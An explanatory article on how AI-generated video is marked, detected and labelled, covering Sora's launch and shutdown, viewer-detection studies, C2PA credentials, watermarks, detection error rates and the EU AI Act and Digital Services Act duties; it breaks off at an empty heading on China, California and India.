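# Labelling and moderating AI-generated video on online platforms

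## AI-generated video and who governs it

AI-generated video is moving imagery, often with sound, that a generative AI model has produced or substantially altered. It now appears alongside camera footage on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. The companies that run these platforms label it so that viewers know AI made or changed what they are watching, and moderate it by restricting what people may post and removing what breaks their rules. Company policy drives much of this work, and in some places the law requires it. No single party controls the whole process. The company whose model generates a clip, the person who posts it and the platform that shows it are usually different, and each may know something about the clip that the others do not.

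### What the tools produce

A text-to-video tool turns a written description, called a prompt, into a clip. An image-to-video tool sets a still picture in motion. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes one such tool, Sora, as a diffusion model, meaning that it began with a video that looked like static and removed the noise over many steps until a scene remained. Sora handled many frames at a time, which helped it keep a person or object looking the same after a moment out of view. It could also animate a photograph, extend an existing video or fill in missing frames. In those last two cases, the result combines camera footage with generated footage, so the term "AI-generated" can refer to video that is wholly or partly generated.

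Viewers could often recognize early AI-generated clips by their errors. When OpenAI first sold access to Sora, it conceded in *Sora is here* (2024) that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over long stretches. Less than ten months later, the company released Sora 2, which added synchronized dialogue and sound effects. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), if a basketball player missed a shot, older models might make the ball jump to the hoop because the prompt had asked for a basket, while in Sora 2 the ball would rebound off the backboard. OpenAI was describing its own product, and it admitted that Sora 2 still made plenty of mistakes. Still, viewers who had learned to look for impossible motion had fewer clues than before.

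### How well people can tell by eye

Untrained viewers do only somewhat better than chance at telling AI-generated video from real video. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 clips, half real and half AI-generated, and asked them to say which kind each one was after watching it. The participants were aged 18 to 70, and none reported professional experience with AI, computer graphics or video production. The clips were silent and lasted roughly 8 to 12 seconds. Participants could replay them as often as they liked, and the researchers did not tell them how many were AI-generated.

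The AI clips were made using text-to-video, image-to-video and outpainting, in which a model extends real footage beyond its original frame. Participants were right 60% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Kind of clip | Clips shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-video | 6 | 79% |
| Real footage | 18 | 64% |
| Outpainting | 6 | 49% |
| Text-to-video | 6 | 43% |

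Text-to-video clips were the hardest to detect, and participants judged them real more often than not. Accuracy also varied with subject matter. Participants recognized real nature footage as real only about 48% of the time, and they detected 61% of outpainted nature scenes but only 32% of outpainted historical ones.

The figures for individual techniques are less reliable. The study used two clips per technique for each subject, so the 32% reflects reactions to two particular videos. The researchers also appear to have used a different tool for each technique (Google's Veo 3 for text-to-video, Lightricks' LTX Video for image-to-video, Alibaba's Wan VACE for outpainting), so the high score for image-to-video may reflect LTX Video more than the technique. The designers who made the clips produced several candidates for each condition, and the study used the best, so a careless clip in a real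 feed may be easier to spot.

In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants answered "AI" for about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones, so they often mistook AI video for real footage and real footage for AI. The authors also conclude that people lean towards assuming a video is synthetic, but their averages don't support this, since half the clips were AI-made and roughly 47% of all answers were "AI".

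It is uncertain how far this carries over to a social media feed. People scrolling have sound, captions, account names and other people's comments to help them, all of which the experiment removed. But nobody asks them to check for AI, and few are likely to replay a ten-second clip to look for odd edges. Sarfraz and colleagues also cite 2020 research by Korshunov and Marcel in which good deepfakes confused viewers in 75.5% of cases. A deepfake is AI-generated or manipulated media that resembles real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Neither result gives much reason to rely on viewers to spot AI-generated video by eye.

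### The chain of actors

If the picture does not show where a clip came from, somebody who knows has to pass that information on. The toolmaker, a company such as OpenAI or Google, is best placed to start because it knows its own model made the clip. It can refuse the prompt, block the finished video, or attach a provenance signal, which is information carried in or with the file about where the video came from and how it was made. At the launch of the Sora app, every video carried a visible watermark and Content Credentials, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Content Credentials are signed metadata in a format set by an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The toolmaker cannot know what somebody will later claim about the clip.

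Uploaders write the caption and choose the platform, and many of them know how the video was made, so platforms ask them to declare any use of AI. This is known as creator disclosure. But uploaders who want to deceive viewers have good reason not to disclose AI use, and honest uploaders may be reposting a video without knowing its origin.

After a video is uploaded, the hosting platform usually decides what viewers learn about its origin. Its main tool is the AI label, a notice beside or over the video that AI made or altered it. A platform can base the label on the uploader's declaration or on a provenance signal in the file. If it has neither, it can run a classifier, a model that estimates from the content alone whether a video is AI-made. A classifier works without anyone's cooperation, but it can miss AI video or flag genuine footage.

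Viewers come last in this chain and depend on everyone before them. The person depicted is partly outside it, because someone whose face or voice appears in a clip may have had no part in making it and may never come across it. Sora gave this person an unusually large role through a feature called "characters". Users recorded a short video and audio sample, which verified their identity and captured their likeness, and then chose who could use their likeness. They could later withdraw permission or remove any video that included them. These controls applied only on OpenAI's own service, so if somebody reposted such a video on TikTok, the person in it would have to take the matter up with TikTok.

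In the Sora app, OpenAI provided both the video generator and the platform. Users generated clips, remixed one another's and watched them in a feed that held only generated video, so viewers already knew where every clip came from. TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X mix AI clips with other video, such as news reports and holiday footage. When a Sora clip is posted to one of them, viewers can no longer infer its origin from the feed. Identifying it as AI-generated then depends on whether the file still carries a signal of its origin and whether the platform reads that signal. An unlabelled clip in a mixed feed may be camera footage or AI video that nobody marked or declared.

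### Origin, authenticity and truth

An AI label indicates a video's origin, that is, whether AI made or altered it. Viewers may also want to know whether the video is authentic, meaning that the event happened and the clip is a record of it, and whether the message that comes with the video is true. People easily confuse these three questions, though their answers can differ.

Whether a video was made with AI is a separate question from whether its message is accurate. Suppose a museum wants to show how a local bridge collapsed a century ago. Nobody filmed the collapse, so the museum generates ten seconds of video from the inquiry report and posts it with the correct date and cause. The message is accurate, although the clip is not a record of the collapse. Now suppose somebody films a flooded street on a phone, and two years later a stranger reposts the footage as last night's flood in another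 town. The footage is real, but the message is false. A platform that labelled AI-generated video perfectly would label the museum's clip but not the flood footage.

The label does its job, which is to tell viewers that a video was AI-generated. Problems arise when viewers read it as a warning that the content is false, or take its absence as a guarantee that the content is true. The term "deepfake" adds to the confusion because it combines how a video was made with whether it is authentic. The museum's clip might count as a deepfake if it looked like archive film and nothing told viewers otherwise, but the same clip with a clear caption probably would not.

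In the *Sora System Card*, OpenAI observed that a generated scene of a protest can be legitimate creative work, but that the same scene can be disinformation if somebody presents it as a current event. The prompt and the output may be identical in both cases, so a filter at the point of generation cannot distinguish them. OpenAI concluded that trying to prevent every misuse of this kind was neither practical nor advisable. This leaves those who handle the video later, and can see its caption, to judge whether the message is true.

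### From the promises of 2024 to the end of Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, and within three months two large platform companies had extended their labelling. TikTok announced on May 9 that it was starting to label AI-generated content from certain other platforms automatically by reading its Content Credentials. *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (TikTok, 2024) describes the company as the first video-sharing platform to adopt these credentials. The method works only on files that arrive with their credentials intact.

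Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began labelling a wider range of video, audio and images the same month. Its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had recommended a change in February. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the labels, which now read "AI info", appeared when Meta detected industry-standard indicators of AI images or when people disclosed that their uploads were AI content. Meta mentions indicators only for images, which suggests that it at first relied mostly on uploaders to disclose AI video.

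OpenAI released Sora as a product on December 9, 2024, to paying ChatGPT subscribers in most countries, though not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Users could make clips of up to 20 seconds. The site had feeds of community creations, but it was chiefly a tool for making video.

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2 together with the Sora app, a social network that was free and open by invitation to iPhone users in the United States and Canada. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) described the app as OpenAI's biggest attempt so far to make its AI tools social, and noted that Meta had already made similar moves. The app went viral and raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). OpenAI had hoped that Sora would become another mass-market sensation after ChatGPT, according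 to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Press reports attributed the closure more to money and computing power than to moderation. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing capacity and that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that the company had also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT.

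The Sora website and app closed on April 26, 2026, less than seven months after the app's launch. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list for developers of models being retired, gives the same date for every version of Sora 2 and recommends no replacement. In November 2026, OpenAI's launch post for Sora 2 still said the product was no longer available.

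The model may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a plan to bring it back, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarized the details in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). OpenAI was negotiating with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers, whose founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora. The startup would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the company. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let it run Sora on its own. Neither had commented publicly. They were discussing a professional tool, with no sign of a new public feed.

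xAI and Google carried on with their own video models after Sora closed, and the closure did not remove clips that users had already posted elsewhere. While the app was running, OpenAI kept internal image and audio search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Its help page on the closure says that the company will permanently delete data associated with people's use of Sora after any final export period, but does not mention the search tools. In a complaint that accompanies Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026), civil society critics objected that the shutdown offered no redress for harms that continue after the app has gone. A person who appears in one of those clips without having agreed to it may only be able to turn to the platform that now hosts the copy.

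## Marking a video as AI-made when it is generated

The company that runs a video generator can mark a clip before anyone else handles it, and laws in the EU and elsewhere now require some form of marking. If the museum in the earlier example uses a commercial tool to generate its ten-second clip of a collapsing bridge, the toolmaker can attach a signed record to the file, add a plain metadata tag, hide a signal in the pixels or print a logo over the picture. It can also leave the clip unmarked and keep a searchable record of it. These methods differ in how much they reveal about the clip and how well they survive copying.

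### Content Credentials

Content Credentials contain the most detail. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the generating software starts with assertions, which are statements about the file. For the museum's clip, one assertion would list the video's source as a trained AI model. Others might give the time of creation or identify a photograph of the bridge that the museum supplied as a starting image.

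A further assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding, ties these statements to this particular video. It contains a cryptographic hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the file's data. If anyone alters that data, even slightly, the formula gives a different string. If someone moves the museum's record to another clip, a checking program will find a mismatch.

The software then lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which is usually stored inside the video file.

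A signature is useful only if people can find out whose it is. Each signer therefore has a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to, say, OpenAI. C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities it accepts, because otherwise anybody could issue a certificate in OpenAI's name.

To check the clip, a program called a validator confirms that the signature matches the claim and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on the trust list. It then recomputes the video's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A trusted time stamp lets the validator accept an old signature if the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

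If all these checks pass, the validator has established that the named signer signed these assertions and that the video has not changed since, but not that the assertions are correct. This limit is deliberate, as C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". A valid credential also has no bearing on the caption.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes several ways a valid credential can contain false information. A signer can add a credential to an old file and assert anything about the file's history. When an app signs on a personal computer, the computer's owner can usually modify the app, including the part that writes the assertions. A toolmaker's data centre is much harder to tamper with, so a credential that OpenAI signs on its own servers deserves more trust than one signed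 on somebody's laptop. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can reflect this difference in security, but platforms have no settled way to show it to viewers.

An accurate credential can mislead too. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses a generative "erase" tool on an unimportant detail of a genuine photograph. The credential correctly records that AI altered the picture, but if a website shows only that AI was involved, the genuine photograph looks fake. Their report proposes showing which region changed, with a thumbnail of the original where possible.

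A missing credential does not prove that a video is real or AI-made, since most cameras and many generators do not attach one. People may still trust a video less without it. According to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, a lack of C2PA metadata can also make content less trusted in C2PA-based systems.

### The IPTC source-type tag

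A toolmaker can also declare AI use with a single metadata field. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media, publishes a vocabulary called Digital Source Type, in which the value for fully generated media is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Writing this value into the museum's clip requires no key, certificate or trust list, and any program that reads metadata can find it.

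This simple tag has no signature, so anyone with a metadata editor can delete it, change it or add it to camera footage, and no validator can detect the edit. Toolmakers can still use it to mark clips for platforms that want them marked.

Toolmakers store tags from the same vocabulary in different places. IPTC reported in 2026 that Meta AI wrote the tag in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google placed it inside a C2PA manifest. Software that looks in only one place will miss clips marked in the other. OpenAI and Google also used different versions of the C2PA standard, and some platforms' software did not handle them equally well. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the tag in both the ordinary metadata and the C2PA manifest.

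### Invisible watermarks

Credentials and tags are metadata, which the video file stores separately from the picture. If a visitor to the museum's page makes a screen recording of the video, the new file shows the same falling bridge but has none of the original metadata. An invisible watermark is embedded in the picture itself.

Most current systems use a pair of neural networks: an encoder that makes small changes to the pixels and a decoder that later detects them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained such a pair for Google's AI imagery. The encoder f takes an image x and a string of bits c, called the payload, and produces a marked image f(x, c). Training then applies a random transformation τ, such as compression or resizing, and the decoder g tries to recover c from τ(f(x, c)). The pair is rewarded for recovering the bits correctly,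 provided the visible difference between x and f(x, c) stays below a limit ε.

In this set-up, invisibility, durability and payload length trade off against one another. A higher ε permits stronger changes, which survive more damage but are easier for viewers to notice. A longer payload can identify the model or the particular clip, but each additional bit has to survive within the same limit on visible change. Google trains for detection and payload separately because checking whether the watermark is present is easier than recovering the whole message. To check for the watermark, the detector outputs a score, and after training Google sets a threshold above which the score counts as a detection.

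Google needed a lot of human labour to judge whether a watermark was invisible, because Gowal and colleagues found that no automatic measure of image quality could replace people. Team members compared original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team generally aimed for a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to guessing. Outside raters saw only one version and reported any flaws. Logos in a few flat colours, slow gradients and sparse drawings were hard to mark without visible traces. Leaving such content unmarked improves the trade-off for everything else but creates gaps in coverage.

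Google adds SynthID after generation, in a separate step that does not depend on the generating model, so one detector can cover all of the company's current and future models. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. However, most of the published evidence is about still images, and video poses a further difficulty.

A codec, the software that compresses a video, stores mainly the differences between frames and discards fine detail that viewers would hardly miss. This can remove faint watermarks, which consist of such detail. *Video Seal* (2024) introduced an openly available video watermark that uses one network to embed the mark and another to read it. During training, the video was compressed between these two steps so that both networks learned to cope with codecs. The paper also introduced a way to spread the mark over time, so that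 the embedding network does not have to run on every high-resolution frame.

Version 1.0 of Video Seal carries 256 bits. For each bit, the decoder averages its readings over all the frames before choosing a 0 or a 1, so it can still get the right result when a few frames are badly compressed. In the tests for *Pixel Seal* (2025), a later watermark for images and video, compression with the common codecs H.264 and HEVC still reduced the number of recovered bits for every method, and by more than image compression did.

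In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) compared openly available watermarks from different developers under the same conditions. They compressed marked video at several strengths, and in some tests halved its resolution or cropped it first. Pixel Seal gave the best overall balance of quality, robustness and computing requirements for video. They used only six clips of two and a half seconds each for the video tests, and treat those results as descriptive.

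### How many false alarms a detector raises

A watermark decoder produces bits from any video, marked or not, so someone has to decide how closely those bits must match the expected pattern to count as a watermark. A looser threshold detects more damaged watermarks but also mislabels more genuine footage as AI-made.

Suppose that a watermark contains 64 bits, and that each bit the decoder reads from an unmarked video has a one-in-two chance of matching the expected value. Requiring all 64 to match would be safe but fragile, since compression often flips some of them. So the detector accepts a video if at least 48 match. To find the false-alarm rate, one counts the ways in which 48, 49 and so on up to 64 bits can match, and divides by the number of possible 64-bit strings:

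P = [C(64, 48) + C(64, 49) + … + C(64, 64)] / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁵

Here C(64, 48) is the number of ways to choose 48 positions out of 64. On a large platform, the false-alarm rate would produce about 390 false alarms in every 10 million unmarked uploads. Requiring 56 matches cuts the rate to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one false alarm in 3.6 billion uploads.

The stricter rule tolerates only 8 wrong bits, compared with 16 under the looser one. If compression gives each bit of a marked video a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the two rules perform very differently:

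| Matches required | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million unmarked uploads | Marked videos detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | About 390 | 99% |
| 56 of 64 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 0.003 | 36% |

A longer payload eases this conflict, because a detector can allow many errors and still require more matches than would plausibly occur by chance. With only 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance in about one in 65,000 unmarked videos, or around 150 false alarms in 10 million.

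The calculation assumes the detector looks for a single known pattern. If it compares every upload with a million patterns, one for each registered clip, the false-alarm rate can be up to a million times higher. At 56 matches, the rate would then be about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 2,800 false alarms in 10 million uploads. A toolmaker that wants only to signal "AI-made" can avoid this by putting the same pattern in all its clips, but then the watermark can't identify individual clips.

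Real detectors may also differ from the coin-toss model. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested TrustMark, an image watermark whose own detector accepts any bits that error correction can turn into a valid code. Every version reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images. The researchers recommend checking for one expected payload instead. They also found that the same marked file could give different bits on different types of processor, because the machines converted colours differently.

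Confirming that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate takes many test items. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a detector would have to check 3,688 independent unmarked items without a false alarm before testers could put its rate below one in a thousand with the usual 95% interval. Gowal and colleagues distrust low rates derived from assumptions, and measure SynthID on large datasets instead. Their published comparison sets every method to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which makes the comparison fair. At that rate, however, 10 million unmarked uploads would produce 10,000 false alarms, so a platform would want a much stricter setting.

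### Visible watermarks and the toolmaker's own search

Viewers can recognize a visible watermark without a detector. Someone who knows what Sora was can tell that AI made the museum's clip by seeing the Sora logo move across it. When the app launched, every video had a visible watermark. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), "many" outputs had moving watermarks that included the creator's name, and videos made from photographs of real people always had them when shared. A moving watermark is harder to crop out than one fixed in a corner.

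Visible watermarks are harder for software than for people to detect reliably across millions of videos. They are also easy to forge, since anyone can paste a logo onto genuine footage. Young and colleagues therefore see them as useful for establishing a habit of disclosure among honest users, but as weak protection against anyone else.

The toolmaker can also keep a record of what it has generated and search it later. OpenAI reported that its search tools for Sora could trace videos "with high accuracy", but gave no figures and did not explain how the tools worked.

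Such a search can use fingerprints, also known as soft hashes. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint changes little when someone compresses or resizes the video. The toolmaker computes and stores a fingerprint of each clip at generation. To check a suspicious copy, the toolmaker computes its fingerprint and looks for close matches. The method adds nothing to the clip, so an uploader has no mark to remove.

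The risk of a wrong match grows with the size of the archive. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimate that a service with millions of items needs a false-match rate of 10⁻⁷ or lower for each comparison. With 10 million stored clips, a rate of 10⁻⁷ would still produce about one false match per search on average. Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches, and note that storing fingerprints for every frame and soundtrack is expensive. The method also works only as long as the company keeps running the search.

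### What survives copying, and who can read it

| Method | Re-encoding | Cropping | Screen recording | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | Hash stops matching | Hash stops matching | Disappear | Anyone with a validator |
| IPTC tag | Survives if the software copies metadata | Survives if the software copies metadata | Disappears | Anyone with a metadata reader |
| Invisible watermark | Often survives, weaker after heavy compression | Often survives a moderate crop | May survive | Anyone with access to the detector |
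| Visible watermark | Survives | Disappears if outside the crop | Survives | Any viewer |
| Toolmaker's search | Usually still finds the clip | Less reliable after a large crop | May still find the clip | The toolmaker |

Content Credentials can survive an edit if every program in the chain supports the standard. An editing tool that does can write a new manifest that refers to the old one and sign the result. This chain often breaks when a video is uploaded to social media. The entry for invisible watermarks and screen recording is the least certain in the table. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes watermarks as more durable than metadata when people take screenshots of images, but the video tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues did not include screen recording.

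A public watermark detector lets journalists and small platforms check a clip themselves, but it also lets an attacker keep altering a clip until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues advise toolmakers to take precautions before opening a detector to the public, such as using several watermarks or separate keys. Google at first limited its SynthID verification service to trusted testers, but by September 2026 researchers could check a file through Gemini, its chatbot.

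The privacy risks depend on what the toolmaker records. Content Credentials can include a creator's identity and the location of a recording. C2PA allows people to redact some of this information, but the World Privacy Forum notes that certain assertions cannot be redacted and that products may not follow the standard's advice on user control. When a company signs clips on its own servers, the certificate can name the company and leave out the museum employee who typed the prompt. For people who sign their own work, Microsoft has released an open-source prototype that hides the signer's identity but still lets others verify the signature.

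Sora's visible watermark showed every viewer the creator's name. An invisible watermark is more discreet, but if it contains an identifier, the toolmaker could trace a clip to an account. Search tools require the company to keep information about everything its users make. Even fingerprints may reveal something, because researchers have reconstructed recognizable images from several common types of fingerprint.

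Open-weight models are a problem for all five methods. Anyone can download such a model and run it on a private computer, where no company signs the file, adds a watermark or stores a fingerprint. A developer can build the watermark into the model itself. Stable Signature, for example, trains an image watermark into the part of the model that produces the final picture. A watermark added in a separate step after generation, like SynthID, is easier to maintain, but anyone running an open-weight model can skip that step.

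### The case for combining marks

Young and colleagues argue for linking Content Credentials, which are detailed but easy to lose, to an invisible watermark, which lasts longer but holds very little. The toolmaker stores a copy of the signed manifest in a database and puts the manifest's reference number in the watermark. If a platform strips the metadata from the museum's clip, a validator can read the number, fetch the manifest and run the usual checks.

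To find out how much this would help, the Microsoft team considered media that a company had generated and signed online, with a manifest, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. They worked through 60 combinations of results that a validator might encounter after attacks or errors. Twenty gave high confidence, either because the attached manifest passed every check or because the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. No fingerprint match was enough by itself. The team recommends fingerprints for forensic work and advises companies to show the public only high-confidence results.

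That advice works poorly for ordinary social media video. When a platform re-encodes the museum's clip, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash will no longer match. Young and colleagues' scheme then gives low confidence, because the validator can't distinguish re-encoding from tampering. A validator that followed their recommendation would show viewers nothing about the clip, even though the toolmaker had marked it twice.

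A platform can decide whether to add an AI label without knowing whether the file is unchanged. If a toolmaker puts a certain watermark only in its generated video, detecting that watermark is good evidence that AI was involved, even if the hash no longer matches. The platform still can't tell from the watermark how much of the video AI made, and the "erase" attack exploits this. A surviving watermark can therefore justify a label that says AI made or altered the video, but a more specific statement requires the credential.

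Kazempourradi and colleagues measured how well watermarks and fingerprints make up for each other's failures. Together, the two methods identified 69% of the altered image copies in a shared test. For video, watermarks identified more copies than fingerprints did. However, embedding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals. A toolmaker that uses both methods should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

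### Which tools mark their output

OpenAI adopted a combined approach for images in May 2026. It joined C2PA's conformance programme, which certifies that products follow the standard, and began adding Google's SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It also opened a preview of a public tool that checks images for C2PA metadata and SynthID. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the file may have lost its marks. In July OpenAI extended SynthID and the checking tool to audio, and in October it announced an expansion to text in the EU. None of these announcements added SynthID to video.

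In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues tested which AI markers popular video tools were attaching to their output (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street, and eight produced a video. They inspected each file's metadata, ran the file through a public C2PA validator and asked Gemini to look for SynthID.

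| Tool | Metadata | SynthID | Visible watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | Content Credentials | No | No |
| CapCut | Content Credentials | No | Yes |
| Gemini | Content Credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Grok | Content Credentials | No | No |
| OpenAI (Sora 2) | Content Credentials | No | No |
| HappyHorse | Plain AI tag | No | Yes |
| Kling AI | Plain AI tag | No | Yes |
| Luma | None | No | Yes |

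Every video had at least one mark, but only Gemini's had all three. The Sora 2 clip came from OpenAI's developer site three days before the company withdrew the model. It lacked the moving watermark seen on videos from the app, so a platform that discarded its metadata would have removed the only mark the researchers found. Luma's clip had a logo but no mark that the researchers' tools could read automatically.

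These results cover one video per tool. The researchers could look for SynthID but not for watermarks whose detectors other companies keep private, so some of the clips may contain invisible marks that the researchers could not detect. Such marks would be of little use to a platform without access to the detectors.

Well-known tools make marking look more common than it is. In an earlier study, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found machine-readable marks in the output of 19 (38%). The journal *Policy & Internet* published the study in 2026 as *Missing the Mark*. Metadata was the most common method, used by 12 systems, but only five of those used C2PA. Eight systems added an invisible watermark, some only to certain images.

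The results depended heavily on who ran the system. Eight out of ten companies that offered their own models directly to the public marked their images, compared with six out of 15 apps that openly used another company's model and three out of 15 apps that did not disclose whose model they used. The 2026 test mostly covered companies with their own models, so its higher figures do not show that marking has spread to the rest of the market.

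The remaining ten systems ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and only two of them produced marked images. Several were based on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which supply an open-source watermarking library for some of their models. The researchers had the matching detector but found no watermark in images from many of these systems.

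## Deciding which videos must be labelled

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required companies to put software-readable marks on nearly all video their generators produce. It has also required some users of those generators to label deepfakes so that viewers know they are artificial. It can be hard to decide whether a particular clip is a deepfake. Platforms' own rules, which bind many uploaders whom the law exempts, use slightly different criteria for which videos need a label.

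### The two duties in the EU's AI Act

Both duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 50(2) applies to providers, meaning companies that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. They must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format and give people a way to detect the mark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a watermark that only the provider can read would not be enough. The marks and detectors must together be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible, but providers may choose the technique.

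Providers need not mark standard edits or changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. An open-source licence does not exempt a finished system from the marking duty. However, someone who publishes only a model that others build into a system has no such duty, so the law leaves part of the open-weight problem unsolved.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the people and organizations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first see the clip, so a deployer cannot rely on the toolmaker's invisible watermark. For the clip of the collapsing bridge, the museum would be the deployer, not the employee who typed the prompt. If the museum ordered a film and left all decisions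 about AI to an agency, the agency would be the deployer. The rule also covers companies outside the EU if they foresee that people in the EU will see the clip, for example because they post it on the open internet.

Private individuals are largely exempt. The deployer's duty does not apply to "purely personal, non-professional activity", such as, in the European Commission's example, individuals making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. Regular income makes an activity professional, so a creator who lives on advertising revenue has to disclose a fake flood video, while somebody who posts the same video as a joke does not. In June, Garina (2026) wrote in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the draft guidelines might require individuals to disclose deepfakes they published on matters of public interest, but the Commission's example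 in the final version suggests otherwise. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the exemption could cover a large share of social media users.

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and Article 50 began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It gave providers whose generators were on the market before August 2 until December 2, 2026, to meet the marking rules. Deployers got no extra time, but they do not have to label deepfakes they made before August 2. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower figure.

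Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on June 10, 2026. The Commission found the Code adequate on July 8, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). It has one section for providers and one for deployers. Providers who sign commit to several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains.

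Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the law. In the text of the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU (2026) notes that such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The main benefit of signing is simpler supervision, since authorities will focus on whether the company has kept to the Code. Companies that have not signed must justify their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

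On November 18, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the provider section, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include xAI, which makes Grok, or ByteDance, which makes CapCut, but both companies must still obey Article 50.

### What EU law expects of platforms

A platform that only hosts other people's videos is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not oblige it to label them. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and labels and to help viewers recognize AI content. But a platform that offers its own video generator is a provider and has to mark what the generator produces. It is also a deployer when it uses AI for its own purposes, such as marketing.

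A platform's main obligations come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has stricter rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their services, including risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights. Under Article 35(1)(k), the measures they can take include prominently marking generated or manipulated video and giving users an easy way to indicate such content.

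The DSA makes labelling an option rather than a direct duty, although Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that official guidance has made it a clear expectation. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels when users reshare a video. Signatories of the EU's 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, committed to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI. A platform's measures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but none of these documents specifies what a label should look like or how many wrong labels are acceptable.

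Article 35(1)(k) is broader than the AI Act's disclosure duty in two respects. It covers realistic but misleading video made with any technique, so it can apply to conventional computer graphics or footage from a video game. It also applies whether or not the uploader was acting professionally, because it concerns risks on the platform. A hobbyist's fake flood video might spread widely without anyone breaking Article 50(4), but the platform would still have to consider whether videos like it pose a systemic risk.

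Platforms can also create labelling obligations for themselves. Article 14 of the DSA requires them to enforce their own terms and conditions, and Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that these include any labelling rules for users. Once TikTok tells uploaders to disclose realistic AI video, for example, it has to enforce that rule.

### China, California and India

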